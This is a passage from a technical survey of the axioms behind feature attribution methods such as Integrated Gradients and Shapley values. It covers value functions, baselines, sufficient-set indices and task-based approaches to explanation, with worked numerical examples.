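To repair the claim, Lundstrom and colleagues add an axiom called non-decreasing positivity. If moving any feature from its baseline value towards its actual value never lowers the output, no feature may get a negative attribution. The methods that satisfy this axiom along with completeness, linearity and dummy are exactly the averages of monotone path methods. The proof takes a smooth network and adds a linear function steep enough that the sum never falls. The sum is then much like a cost function, so Friedman's theorem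 can be applied to it. Linearity then allows the attributions of the linear function, which dummy and completeness already determine, to be subtracted. The new axiom seems easy to accept, but it is a further assumption. Lundstrom and colleagues left open whether, without it, a method that uses no paths could satisfy the original axioms.

Lundstrom and colleagues found the same fault in two later papers. Xu, Venugopalan and Sundararajan claimed in 2020 that path methods are unique if one also requires that a feature's units of measurement not matter. The counterexample is a path that goes all the way round the square before crossing it diagonally, rescaled to fit each input. It satisfies the added requirement but gives −2/3 and 5/3 for x₁x₂² at (1, 1). Sundararajan and Najmi's derivation of Integrated Gradients from proportionality, also from 2020, assumed that one can always split an attribution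 into two valid cost shares. A method that reports F(x′) − F(x) for a one-input model, and so gets the sign backwards, can't be split that way, even though it meets the conditions Sundararajan and Najmi stated. Both results hold once one adds non-decreasing positivity.

The claim about symmetry fails for a different reason. Symmetry applies to two features only when they have the same value in the input and the same value in the baseline. Lerma and Lucas prove that in this case a strictly monotone path satisfies symmetry only if the two features stay equal along the whole path. When the features differ in either the input or the baseline, symmetry does not constrain the path.

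Their counterexample is a curve that becomes straight whenever the two features match. They say that it is monotone, but it isn't always: between (0, 0) and (1, 3), the first coordinate dips to about −0.56 before rising to 1. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn give a cleaner one for inputs between 0 and 1:

γᵢ(t) = x′ᵢ + (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) t^((xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²).

For x₁x₂ at (1, 1) with baseline (0, 0), both coordinates equal t, so the path is straight and each feature gets 0.5. At (1, 0.5), the coordinates are t and 0.5t^(1/4), and integrating along that curve attributes 0.4 to x₁ and 0.1 to x₂, while Integrated Gradients attributes 0.25 to each. Both methods satisfy symmetry, so symmetry alone is not enough to choose between them.

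Lerma and Lucas admit that such curves are artificial and see no reason to give up the straight line without some justification. Other researchers use curved paths for practical reasons. *Guided Integrated Gradients* (2021) uses an adaptive path to reduce noise in the attributions, and includes a proof that the method satisfies symmetry. *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025), which proposes its own curved path, still cites the refuted 2017 theorem that only the straight line satisfies symmetry for every function.

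### The axioms that do single it out

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn give several lists of axioms and prove, for each list, that Integrated Gradients is the only method that satisfies every axiom in it. Each column of the table is one list.

| Requirement | Symmetry and units | Proportionality | Symmetric monotonicity | Symmetric monotonicity, version for kinks | Monomials |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linearity | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
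| Completeness | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | |
| Dummy | Yes | | Yes | Yes | |
| Non-decreasing positivity | Yes | Yes | Yes | | |
| Uses a single path | Yes | | | | |
| Symmetry | Yes | | | | |
| Affine scale invariance | Yes | Yes | | | |
| Proportionality | | Yes | | | |
| Symmetric monotonicity | | | Yes | Yes | |
| Fixed split of monomials | | | | | Yes |
| Continuity | | | | | Yes |

The monomial list applies to analytic functions, smooth functions that a power series can represent. The other lists also cover networks with ReLU and max, wherever Integrated Gradients is defined.

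**Affine scale invariance** means that a feature's units don't affect its attribution. If someone converts a temperature input from Fahrenheit to Celsius and adjusts the model to match, the attributions must stay the same. For a path method, this forces every path to be a stretched copy of one path from all zeros to all ones. Every feature starts at 0 and ends at 1 on that path, so symmetry applies to every pair. The features must therefore stay equal along the path, which makes it and all its stretched copies straight.

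The curved path above violates this axiom. If we measure x₂ in units half as large, the input (1, 0.5) becomes (1, 1) and the model becomes x₁x₂/2. The path is now straight, and the attributions change from 0.4 and 0.1 to 0.25 each, although only the units changed. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn also tried to exclude such paths by strengthening symmetry, so that exchanging two features' values in both the input and the baseline would exchange their attributions. That wasn't enough, because a path can take a right-angled detour for one input and the mirror image of that detour for the mirrored input.

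**Proportionality** requires credit in proportion to the inputs when the output depends only on their sum and the baseline is zero. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn justify it with investors who share a return that depends only on the total invested, and they admit that it seems more sensible there than in machine learning. Models rarely add inputs such as a patient's age and blood pressure without weighting them. But the axiom has a natural use when combined with affine scale invariance. Many simple classifiers calculate a weighted sum of the inputs and pass it through a curve. If we rescale each input to absorb its weight, the two axioms together require each feature's credit to be proportional to its term in the weighted sum. Someone who finds that obvious has a reason to prefer Integrated Gradients to the Shapley value, at least for those models.

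**Symmetric monotonicity** compares features by their credit per unit of change from the baseline, Aᵢ/(xᵢ − x′ᵢ). If the slope of model F in feature i is no greater than the slope of model G in feature j everywhere between the baseline and the input, then feature i's credit per unit in F can't exceed feature j's in G. A feature whose value equals its baseline gets zero credit.

It follows that features with equal slopes must get equal credit per unit, even if they are different features in different models. This is enough to calculate attributions without referring to a path. For F = x₁²x₂ with a zero baseline, the slope in x₂ is x₁². The model G = x₁³/3 has the same slope in x₁. By dummy and completeness, x₁ gets all of G, which is x₁²/3 per unit. So x₂ must also get x₁²/3 per unit in F, for a total of x₁²x₂/3. This is a third of the output, and completeness gives the other two thirds to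 x₁. The Shapley value would give each feature half. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn's proof repeats this step for every product of powers and then approximates other functions with polynomials.

### The 100th power

Their most striking example is the model

F(x₁, x₂) = (x₁ − x′₁)¹⁰⁰ (x₂ − x′₂),

with both inputs 2 above their baselines. The output is 2¹⁰⁰ × 2 = 2¹⁰¹, and it would be 0 if either input were at its baseline. The Shapley value therefore splits the credit equally, as it did for min(x₁, x₂), and gives each feature half of 2¹⁰¹.

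Integrated Gradients divides the credit in proportion to the powers. The output is a product of 101 factors of 2, 100 from x₁ and one from x₂, so x₁ gets 100/101 of 2¹⁰¹ and x₂ gets 1/101. In general, if feature i appears to the power mᵢ in such a product (a monomial), its share is mᵢ divided by the sum of all the powers. This rule is an axiom in the last column of the table. Linearity extends it to polynomials, and the continuity axiom extends it to every analytic function by requiring that, as polynomial approximations approach the function, their attributions approach the function's attributions.

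Each split is reasonable for a different purpose, although Lundstrom and Razaviyayn call the equal split naive and the other one equitable. Resetting either input to its baseline reduces the output to zero, so the two are equally necessary, and the equal split makes sense for deciding which input to remove. Increasing x₁'s distance from its baseline by 1% multiplies the output by about 2.7, while the same change to x₂ multiplies it by 1.01, so the other split makes sense for deciding which input to adjust.

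Lundstrom and Razaviyayn themselves conclude that a single best attribution method is unlikely to exist. They note that no cost-sharing method has every desirable property, and suggest that the less common axioms, such as proportionality, indicate the contexts in which Integrated Gradients is preferable. In other contexts, other properties may favour other methods. This claim is more modest than the 2017 one, and the proofs support it. In their survey, Sarpong and Commey similarly count the path among the assumptions that a study should report with its attributions.

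*From Baselines to Transport Geodesics* (Zhang, Lin et al., 2026) separates the choice of path from the division of credit along it. It proves that once the path is fixed, the line integral is the only acceptable way to divide the credit. The main assumption is that a feature's credit depends only on its own contributions from moment to moment. The argument compares the original model with a second one in which feature i contributes exactly as before and the other features contribute nothing. Completeness and dummy give feature i the whole change in the second model's output, which is the integral of its contributions. By the main assumption, feature i must get the same credit in the original model. The argument requires the second model to exist, and it may not exist if the path crosses itself.

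Zhang and colleagues propose choosing the path by optimal transport, the most efficient way of transforming a reference distribution, such as random noise, into the distribution of the training data. In the ideal case, each input's path is a straight line, so the method reduces to Integrated Gradients with a separate baseline for each input. The user no longer picks a baseline but still has to pick the reference distribution. Zhang and colleagues call the result canonical only relative to that transport problem.

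### Applying the method to hidden layers

Researchers also use Integrated Gradients inside a network, to measure how strongly a feature in one layer affects a feature in the next. Apollo Research's *Interpretability*, a post from an AI safety organization, sets out an argument for this under the subtitle "Integrated Gradients is a decent attribution method". If f is the vector of activations in one layer and Fᵢ calculates feature i of the next layer from it, the influence of feature j with a zero baseline is

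Aᵢⱼ = fⱼ ∫₀¹ ∂Fᵢ/∂zⱼ(αf) dα.

The post starts from the four axioms that Sundararajan and colleagues used for path methods and adds a fifth, consistency under coordinate transformations. If we rotate the coordinates of the layer until the activation vector lies entirely along the first axis, the first component must get all the credit, because the others are zero. The axiom is needed because a hidden layer has no obviously correct coordinates. A pixel is a natural unit of an image, but a vector of activations can be described equally well in many rotated coordinate systems, and the attributions shouldn't depend on an arbitrary choice among them.

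The proof sketch has two steps:

1. By Friedman's theorem, any method that satisfies the first four axioms is a weighted average of monotone path methods.
2. Consider a layer whose output grows along the direction of the activation vector but shrinks rapidly if the activations stray sideways. On any path except the straight line, some sideways direction gets positive credit. Since monotone paths never give negative credit, nothing can cancel it, so the average must put all its weight on the straight line.

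A simpler function of the same kind shows how step 2 works. Let the activations be (1, 1), let a be the distance travelled along the direction of (1, 1) and s the distance sideways, and let the output be a(1 − s²). On the straight line from the origin to (1, 1), s is always 0, so all the credit goes to a. A path that goes first to (1, 0) and then up to (1, 1) moves sideways and back. The total output is 1.41, and this path credits about 0.24 of that total to the sideways direction, even though the activations have no sideways component.

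The gap that Lundstrom and colleagues found in 2022 affects step 1. Apollo Research cites the cost-sharing theorem as if it covered every function, but a layer's output can fall when an activation rises, as it does in the post's own test function. The four axioms therefore allow paths that double back. This also affects step 2, which relies on monotone paths to rule out cancellation. Adding non-decreasing positivity repairs step 1. Step 2 then works too, although its stated reason is too broad, because monotone paths can give negative credit when the output falls. For this test function, the total sideways credit can't be negative on a monotone path, because the distance along the activation vector never shrinks.

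Paths that double back are also less artificial in hidden layers than at the input. Conductance, an existing measure of a neuron's importance, follows the hidden activations as the network's input moves in a straight line. Lundstrom and colleagues note that conductance is a path method whose hidden path may not be monotone. A proof that assumes monotone paths excludes it without justification.

The fifth axiom, as the post words it, also fails to exclude the Shapley value. If we rotate the coordinates and then recompute the Shapley value, only the first component differs from the baseline, so it gets all the credit. The Shapley value therefore satisfies the axiom as worded, along with the other four. To exclude it, we have to require that the same path determine the credit in every coordinate system, as step 2 does. That requirement may be reasonable for a hidden layer, but it is stronger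 than the listed axiom.

### Baselines, averages and completeness

Apollo Research says it has no principled way to choose the baseline. Zero is one candidate and the average activation over the training data is another, but the average can be inconsistent from one layer to the next. For example, if an activation is −1 half of the time and 1 the other half, its average is 0. A ReLU turns these values into 0 and 1, with an average of 0.5, but it turns the average input of 0 into 0. The attributions then account for the change in the ReLU's output from 0, while the next layer's baseline is 0.5. A zero baseline has a similar problem with functions such as the sigmoid, which outputs 0.5 for an input of 0.

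The axioms also apply to one data point at a time, while someone looking for a circuit usually wants a score for a whole dataset. Adding up the attributions doesn't work well, because a feature that contributes 3 on one input and −3 on another would appear to have no influence. Apollo Research instead uses the root mean square, which is the square root of the average squared attribution, and acknowledges that this breaks completeness. Suppose the output is 4 on each of two inputs, and one feature gets all the credit on the first input while another gets it all on the second. Each feature's root mean square is about 2.8, so the scores add up to 5.7 rather than 4. Apollo Research considers this average workable in practice, but no axiom supports it.

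In *The Local Interaction Basis*, Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues (2024) used these averaged scores to graph how features interact. They chose Integrated Gradients, citing its uniqueness. Before calculating the scores, they rotate and rescale each layer's activations to discard directions that have no effect on the next layer and to make the remaining interactions sparse. To save time, they also replace the integral with the gradient at the activation itself. This is exact for ReLU with a zero baseline, and they found it a good approximation for GELU, a smoother alternative. However, it can be noticeably off for a single unit. At an activation of 1, GELU outputs 0.84, but the shortcut gives a credit of 1.08. The published scores therefore depart from completeness even before the averaging.

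In an image classifier, the method found features that were more relevant and interacted more sparsely than those found by principal component analysis, a standard alternative. It also helped interpret a small model that did modular addition. It brought no substantial improvement on two language models, GPT2-small and Tinystories-1M. This is weak evidence about the attribution method, since the fault may lie in the choice of coordinates, but the uniqueness argument didn't lead to a useful tool for language models in this case.

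One commenter on the Apollo Research post rejects completeness altogether. The commenter sees no reason to care about the gradient near the baseline and doubts that any sensible method can make attributions add up to the output. A co-author of the post replies that numbers hardly count as attributions unless they meet some such constraint, but adds that they aren't especially confident, which is why they call the method only decent in the title.

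The objection applies to every list in the table. Four of them include completeness, and the monomial rule implies it, because the shares of each monomial add up to the whole. A critic who rejects completeness can use leave-one-out scores. For x₁x₂ at (1, 1), these are 1 and 1, which add up to twice the output but correctly predict what happens when either feature is missing. The post's defenders answer that leave-one-out takes more computation. Testing every connection between two layers of 1,000 features by removal takes about a million runs, whereas Integrated Gradients needs about a thousand gradient calculations for each point sampled on the line.

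## The case that a theorem only moves the choice elsewhere

Accepting every axiom behind the Shapley value doesn't settle what to calculate, because the theorem takes the value function as given. The user still has to define the model's output when some features are absent. Integrated Gradients requires a similar choice of baseline, for hidden layers as well as inputs.

Critics think that how we assign a worth to each subset of features matters more than the formula. Il Idrissi, Fernandes Machado and Charpentier (2025), in *Beyond Shapley Values*, describe attribution as summarizing the worths of the 2ᵈ subsets of d features in d numbers. Shapley's axioms govern the summary, and no summary can make up for badly chosen worths. They conclude that the axioms do little to justify using the Shapley value to explain models. Critics also point out that people choose the axioms, and that other reasonable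 lists of axioms lead to other measures.

### A copied feature

Suppose a model returns its first input, f(x₁, x₂) = x₁, and x₂ is an exact copy of x₁ in the data, perhaps because a table records the same measurement twice. Both features have a mean of 0, so the output for the input (1, 1) is 1 above average, and the Shapley values of the two features must add up to 1.

Three of the four subsets cause no trouble. The expected output is 0 with both features absent, and 1 whenever x₁ is present. The difficulty is v({2}), the output when x₂ = 1 and x₁ is absent. Two rules are common:

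- Replace the absent features independently. Here v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_rest)], where the absent features take values from the data without regard to the present ones. On average x₁ is 0, so v({2}) = 0. In either order x₂ adds nothing and x₁ adds 1, so the attribution is (1, 0).
- Condition on the present features. Here v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S], the average over cases that share the present values. Whenever x₂ is 1, x₁ is 1 too, so v({2}) = 1. Whichever feature joins first adds 1 and the other adds nothing, so the attribution is (1/2, 1/2).

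Researchers call these the interventional and conditional value functions. Each answer is the exact Shapley value for its own game, so each satisfies all four axioms. The axioms give x₂ zero in the interventional game because it is a dummy there, and they give the features equal shares in the conditional game because the features are interchangeable.

The first answer correctly identifies which column the model reads, but computing it requires running the model on inputs such as (0, 1), which never occur. The models x₁, x₂ and 100x₁ − 99x₂ make identical predictions on all real data, but independent replacement gives them attributions of (1, 0), (0, 1) and (100, −99). Conditioning gives (1/2, 1/2) for all three. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar et al.) describes how a dishonest developer can exploit this by building a model that discriminates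 against real people but shows no bias on the unrealistic inputs that the explanation method creates.

Conditioning avoids unrealistic inputs, but it requires estimating how the features depend on one another for every subset. The result also depends on which features we list. For the model x_A x_B with independent features, means of 0 and the input (1, 1), each feature gets 1/2. If we also list C, an exact copy of B, A's share rises to 2/3, and B and C get 1/6 each. This is because the output reaches 1 once A and either copy are present. A comes first in a third of the orders and completes the product in all the others. Kumar and colleagues give the general formulas and point out that two fairness audits of the same function could differ just because one of them listed a redundant column.

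Researchers disagree on which rule SHAP uses. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with the conditional expectation, but their Kernel SHAP algorithm draws the absent features independently of the present ones. For the copied feature, the definition gives (1/2, 1/2) and the algorithm gives (1, 0). *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) calls the interventional value function the most common one and cites Lundberg and Lee for it. Il Idrissi and colleagues cite the same paper for the conditional one.

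### Many Shapley values

Sundararajan and Najmi's phrase "many Shapley values" refers to this situation. They compared conditioning with two alternatives. Baseline Shapley gives every absent feature its value in one chosen baseline input. Random Baseline Shapley averages the result over baselines drawn from a distribution, and is the same as independent replacement when that distribution is the data.

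One test of conditioning used records of 442 diabetes patients and a linear model that ignored seven of the ten features. Conditioning also gave credit to the ignored features, because they were correlated with the ones the model used. It was also sensitive to noise. If a little noise makes every measurement unique, any single feature identifies the patient, so the first feature added gets all the credit. Averaging over the orders then gives all ten features the same attribution. One remedy is to condition on similar values instead of identical ones, but then someone has to decide how similar they must be.

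Sundararajan and Najmi also argue that conditioning breaks linearity. In their example, y gets 22.5 in the model y² and 0 in the model x, but only 13.25 in the sum of the two, because they leave the unused feature out of each separate model. If both features are included throughout, y gets 11.25 in y² and 2 in x, which add up to 13.25. The failure of the dummy axiom is more serious, because x then gets 11.25 in the model y², which never uses x.

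"The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation" proposes stating the axioms for the model instead of the game. Only Baseline Shapley satisfies those axioms once the paper adds demand monotonicity and a requirement that attributions not depend on the features' units. The proof uses the same reduction to cost-sharing that Lundstrom and colleagues criticized in the case of Integrated Gradients. Even if the proof holds, the user still has to choose the baseline.

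In *The Explanation Game*, Merrick and Taly (2019) compared four value functions on a moving company's hiring model. In their data, 90% of applicants are men, half of all applicants are men who lift well, and no women lift well. One version of the model hires every man, and the other hires only men who lift well. For a male applicant who lifts well, the table shows the credit for being male and then for lifting well.

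| Rule for absent features | Model that hires every man | Model that hires men who lift well |
|---|---|---|
| Condition on the present features | 0.05, 0.05 | 0.028, 0.472 |
| Draw the absent features together from the data | 0.10, 0.00 | 0.050, 0.450 |
| Draw each absent feature separately from the data | 0.10, 0.00 | 0.075, 0.475 |
| Draw every possible value equally often | 0.50, 0.00 | 0.375, 0.375 |

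The result in the first row has the same cause as the result for the copied feature. In this example, every applicant who lifts well is a man, so learning that an applicant lifts well raises the expected score from 0.9 to 1, even though the first model ignores lifting. Merrick and Taly object that this result hides the model's bias. The second model treats its two features alike, but only the last rule gives them equal credit. Under the other rules, being male gets less credit than lifting because it is so common.

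The last rule looks best here, but it did badly on a model that predicts whether someone earns more than $50,000. The rule put almost all the credit on capital gains, with a score of −0.79, although more than 90% of people in the data had none. Because the rule drew values evenly from the whole range, nearly every comparison was with someone who had capital gains.

Merrick and Taly show that all of these games except the conditional one are averages of simpler games, each of which compares the input with a single reference input. They therefore think the user should choose references that match the question being asked. For a rejected loan applicant with a predicted default risk of 0.28, they used all applicants as references, and credit score, income and debt-to-income ratio each got a score of 0.00 to two decimal places. When they used only accepted applicants, the scores rose to 0.02,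 0.02 and 0.03. Someone who asks why the lender rejected this applicant and accepted others presumably wants the second comparison.

### Causal value functions

A third family of value functions uses knowledge of what causes what. Parafita, Garriga and colleagues (2025), in *Practical do-Shapley Explanations with Estimand-Agnostic Causal Inference*, use

v(S) = E[Y | do(X_S = x_S)],

the expected outcome if someone set the present features to their actual values and let the consequences follow. Their example is a salary that depends on age, education and seniority. Independent replacement fixes a person's education but ignores its effect on seniority. Conditioning takes that effect into account, but it also changes the person's likely age, and a degree can't make anyone older. The causal version changes seniority and leaves age alone.

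In the copied-feature example, the causal attribution depends on which feature determines the other. If x₁ determines x₂, setting x₂ to 1 does not change x₁, so v({2}) = 0 and the attribution is (1, 0). If x₂ determines x₁, setting x₂ to 1 also sets x₁ to 1, so the attribution is (1/2, 1/2).

Asymmetric Shapley values, another causal method, condition on the present features but count only the orders in which causes join before their effects. If x₂ determines x₁, then x₂ always joins first and the attribution is (0, 1), so the feature that the model never uses gets all the credit. Using this method requires giving up the symmetry axiom.

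So the same model, data and input can lead to (1, 0), (1/2, 1/2) or (0, 1). We can use causal knowledge to select one of them, but we can't tell from the data which feature is a copy of the other, so the causal answers above depend entirely on the direction we assume. Parafita and colleagues assume that the user already knows the causal graph. They also assume that every combination of feature values is possible, which is false when one feature is an exact copy of another.

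### Five choices behind an attribution

Sarpong and Commey organize their taxonomy of additive attribution methods around five choices, one of which is the value function. Not every method involves all five.

| Choice | What the user has to decide | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Value function | What it means for a feature to be absent | Replacing x₁ independently or conditioning on x₂ |
| Reference | What to compare the input with | All loan applicants or only the accepted ones |
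| Path | Which route to take from reference to input | The straight line or a curve in Integrated Gradients |
| Perturbation distribution | Which altered inputs count as nearby | The altered copies to which LIME fits a linear model |
| Conservation rule | What quantity to pass back through the network | The relevance that layer-wise relevance propagation shares out at each layer |

Sarpong and Commey conclude that every attribution method makes assumptions, and that a disagreement between two methods is evidence about the model only to the extent that the methods share those assumptions. The two answers for the copied feature, for instance, don't show that anyone has misunderstood the model.

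### The axioms are a choice too

The axiom that critics most often question is additivity. Kumar and colleagues quote two game theorists, Osborne and Rubinstein, who called it "mathematically convenient" and "not nearly so innocent" as the others. To show what the Shapley value does with models that don't add up separate effects, they use the product model

f(x) = x₁ × x₂ × … × x_d.

When the features are independent and have means of 0, the expected product is 0 if even one feature is absent, because that feature's average is 0. Only the full set of features can give a nonzero product, so every feature gets an equal share of the output, f(x)/d, whatever its value. For the input (100, 2, 1), the output is 200 and each feature gets 66.7.

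How much credit each feature gets depends on the conditions. Suppose two independent features each have a mean of 1, the input is (3, 1), the output is 3, and the average output is 1. The first feature gets the whole difference of 2 between the output and the average output, and the second gets nothing because it is already at its average.

However, additivity may not be the cause of the equal split. The game here is a multiple of a unanimity game, where symmetry and completeness alone require equal shares, so dropping additivity would change nothing. The equal split comes from the value function, which makes features of very different sizes interchangeable.

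Kumar and colleagues also describe a rule that satisfies all the axioms except additivity. It gives zero to dummy features and divides the total equally among the rest. For the linear model 100x₁ + x₂, with independent features, means of 0 and the input (1, 1), this rule gives each feature 50.5. The Shapley value gives 100 and 1, which nearly everyone would prefer. Kumar and colleagues accept that additivity seems necessary for meaningful scores in a linear model, but argue that the Shapley value is as uninformative about a product as the equal split is about a sum.

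Il Idrissi and colleagues consider only completeness essential, because it ties the scores to the quantity the user wants to explain. They describe two large families of rules that satisfy it: the weighted averages over orders that Fisher considered, and rules that divide each group's surplus among its members in any proportions.

A different rule can sometimes do better, since changing the formula can also remove credit from an unused feature. Suppose the model is x₁ + x₂, and an unused third feature has a correlation of 0.8 with x₁. If we divide the output's variance among the three features, the Shapley value gives them 0.34, 0.50 and 0.16, while a rule based on proportional division gives them 0.50, 0.50 and 0.

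### Rival indices for sufficient sets

A minimal sufficient set explains a prediction without starting from the model's average output. Fixing the features in the set guarantees the prediction, whatever values the other features take, and no feature in the set is unnecessary. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (2020) calls Shapley values and minimal sufficient sets "two equally valid perspectives" on what a correct explanation is.

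One prediction can have several such sets, so Biradar, Izza and colleagues (2023), in *Axiomatic Aggregations of Abductive Explanations*, study three ways to combine them into a score for each feature:

- The Holler-Packel index counts the sets that contain the feature.
- The Deegan-Packel index also counts them, but a set with k features counts as 1/k.
- The Responsibility index takes 1/k for the smallest set that contains the feature.

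In their example, a lender approves anyone who is over 20 and borrowing for education, anyone with a credit score above 700, and anyone with more than 50,000 in the bank. An applicant who meets every condition has three minimal sufficient sets: age and purpose together, credit score alone, and bank balance alone. The Holler-Packel index gives all four features a score of 1. The other two indices score age and purpose at 1/2 each, but credit score and bank balance at 1 each.

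All three indices can disagree. Suppose the lender instead approves people over 20 who are either borrowing for education or have a good credit score. For someone who meets all three conditions, the sets are {age, purpose} and {age, credit score}. The Holler-Packel index gives 2 to age and 1 to each of the others, the Deegan-Packel index gives 1 to age and 1/2 to each of the others, and the Responsibility index gives 1/2 to all three.

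Biradar and colleagues prove a uniqueness theorem for each of these indices. All three satisfy symmetry and give zero to features that appear in no minimal sufficient set. Deegan-Packel and Holler-Packel also share a monotonicity axiom, by which a feature's score can't fall if the feature keeps its sets and gains new ones. These two differ only in what the scores must add up to. For Deegan-Packel, the total is the number of sets, and for Holler-Packel, it is the number of sets containing each feature, summed over the features. But a feature's Holler-Packel score is the number of sets containing it, so it is hard to see why anyone would require that total without already having the index in mind.

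Biradar and colleagues prove that no index can satisfy the shared axioms under the more familiar requirement that the scores always add up to 1. If the only sufficient set is feature 1 by itself, feature 1 must get a score of 1. If feature 2 by itself also becomes sufficient, the sufficient sets that contain feature 1 don't change, so monotonicity keeps feature 1's score at 1. By the same reasoning, feature 2 also gets 1, so the scores add up to 2.

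They also tested the indices on a model built to deceive SHAP. The model used race to predict the risk scores of criminal defendants, but switched to irrelevant features when an input looked unrealistic. SHAP ranked race first for 41.6% of defendants, while the three indices ranked it first, sometimes in a tie, for 87% to 95%. This is a good reason to consider sufficient sets when someone may have tampered with a model. It doesn't help much in choosing among the indices, since all three usually ranked race first.

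### Grounds for choosing a value function

Defenders of axioms can accept nearly all of this. A user who accepts a theorem's axioms has to choose only a value function, whereas without the theorem they would also have to choose a formula. Sarpong and Commey argue that stating the axioms "converts an unresolvable empirical dispute into a modeling decision". They give researchers a checklist of ten things to report, including the baseline, the value function and the axioms that the method satisfies. A reader who knows that an attribution of (1/2, 1/2) came from conditioning won't conclude that the model uses both columns. Reporting a choice lets other people question it, though it doesn't show that the choice was right.

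The purpose of an explanation can also favour one value function. Suppose a lender's model uses an applicant's neighbourhood and ignores race, but the two are correlated. A programmer who wants to know whether the code uses race needs independent replacement, which gives race zero credit. An auditor looking for proxies has a reason to condition, because race then gets credit to the extent that it predicts the output. Merrick and Taly regard giving credit to an unused feature as a fault, but it is useful to this auditor.

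Practical considerations can also settle the choice of baseline. Sundararajan and Najmi suggest that an explanation for a rejected loan applicant should use a baseline with the applicant's own age. Age then gets no credit, and the explanation covers only things that the applicant could change. This does not settle whether people can correctly predict the effect of such changes from the scores.

Specialists still disagree about whether to use independent replacement or conditioning in general. Sarpong and Commey report that Janzing and colleagues recommend independent replacement for almost all uses, because conditioning confuses association with causation. Aas and colleagues prefer conditioning for risk management, because independent replacement tests the model on cases that never arise. Sarpong and Commey recommend independent replacement as the default for tabular data, and suggest also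 discussing conditioning where the features have a meaningful structural relationship.

Theory may also help with the choice. Il Idrissi and colleagues describe a recent value function designed to follow the model's formula when features are correlated. For the model x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂, it gives each feature its own term plus half of the product, whereas conditioning adds terms that depend on the correlation. This is a principled way to choose a value function, but the auditor looking for proxies could reasonably reject the principle.

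A uniqueness theorem could settle the choice only if it covered the value function as well as the formula. It would probably have to start from a stated purpose, since the programmer and the auditor need different answers. Without such a theorem, researchers could fix a purpose and ask people who know the data to choose a value function before they see any attributions. If those people consistently chose the same one, the remaining freedom would matter much less than critics think. If they disagreed, the critics would be right that the theorem leaves the main decision open.

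Sundararajan and Najmi prove that conditioning and independent replacement give the same attributions when features are independent, so the choice between them doesn't matter in that case. When features are correlated, an analyst can calculate both sets of attributions. If a conclusion such as "the model relies on x₂" holds under only one of them, the analyst has to justify that value function on grounds other than Shapley's axioms.

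## The case for starting from a task instead of axioms

The programmer and the auditor in the lending example need different attributions because they use them differently. Some researchers therefore start from the use. They consider a measure principled if it is derived from a stated purpose or built up from cases so simple that everyone agrees on the answer. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, regard the usual axioms as useful sanity checks that don't define a correct explanation. Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg (2024), in *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics*, compare explanations to statistics because each one summarizes a complicated function, and argue that researchers therefore have to say which human question the summary answers.

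### Methods before objectives

Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that the field developed its methods before deciding what they were for. They had a language model answer 20 yes-or-no questions about each of 617 papers on explanation from three leading machine-learning conferences. About 77% of the papers proposed a new method, but only 11% formally defined what an explanation should achieve, and 11% included a user study. These figures are approximate because people who checked 25 of the model's answers agreed with 88% of them.

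The same team surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners, mostly academics, who had used explanation methods. Feature attribution was the most popular kind, but its 24 mentions were spread over 16 techniques. When asked why they had picked a method, 53% said it was easy to implement or well documented, 47% said it was popular, and 29% said it had rigorous research behind it. About 44% didn't know how to check the quality of an explanation. Even so, 76% said the method had helped them significantly or moderately. People who had found explanations useful may have been more likely to respond, and few respondents had measured the benefit. None of the questions were about axioms, but the answers suggest that theory of any kind has little influence on which method people use.

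Moshkovitz and colleagues offer counterfactual explanations as a better example to follow. A counterfactual explanation aims to give the smallest change to an input that would change the prediction, so anyone can check whether it succeeds. In their checklist for new papers, they list "axiomatic claims with no evidence" as a pitfall. They would treat a property such as stability as a hypothesis and test it by measuring how well people do a particular task. Completeness also depends on the task. A heat map may correctly highlight a lesion in a mammogram, but it doesn't help a radiologist who has already found the lesion decide what to do next.

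One objection is that deep learning also produced methods long before it had a theory. Moshkovitz and colleagues answer that deep-learning researchers could tell they were making progress because accuracy rose, while explanation research has no comparable signal. In *Explainability Research Must Focus on Foundations rather than Ad hoc Methods*, a blog post about the paper, Srinivas (2026) hopes for a shared challenge like ImageNet, the image-recognition contest. But ImageNet had agreed labels, and benchmarks with known answers are harder to build for explanations. Moshkovitz and colleagues also mainly criticize methods claimed to help users, so their criticism applies less to circuit research done for scientific understanding.

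### Attributions as local approximations

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, propose a general purpose for attributions: to approximate the model near one input with something simpler. If f is the model, x₀ the input and G a class of simple models, the explanation is

g* = the g in G that minimizes E[ℓ(f, g, x₀, ξ)],

where ξ is a random alteration of the input and ℓ measures how badly g matches f on the altered input. The distribution of ξ defines the neighbourhood. Han and colleagues show that eight common methods fit a linear g in this way and differ only in the neighbourhood and the loss ℓ.

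| Method | Altered inputs | What the linear model must match |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Tiny random changes | Gradient |
| SmoothGrad (average gradient over noisy copies) | Larger random changes | Gradient |
| C-LIME | Larger random changes | Output |
| Gradient × Input | The input scaled down very slightly | Gradient |
| Integrated Gradients | The input scaled by a random factor from 0 to 1 | Gradient |
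| LIME | Some features set to zero, with more weight on copies close to the original | Output |
| Kernel SHAP | Some features set to zero, with Shapley weights | Output |
| Occlusion | One feature at a time set to zero | Change in output |

On this account, two methods can disagree without either being wrong, because they approximate the model in different places. For example, suppose the model is f(x) = x² for inputs between 0 and 2, and we want to explain its output at x = 2. The gradient there is 4, which gives the line 4x − 4. This line is off by 0.01 at x = 1.9, but at x = 0 it gives −4 when the model returns 0. Occlusion compares the outputs at x = 2 and x = 0, which gives the line 2x. This line is exact at both points but off by 0.19 at x = 1.9. The gradient is therefore better for predicting the effect of a small change, and occlusion is better for predicting the effect of removing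 the feature.

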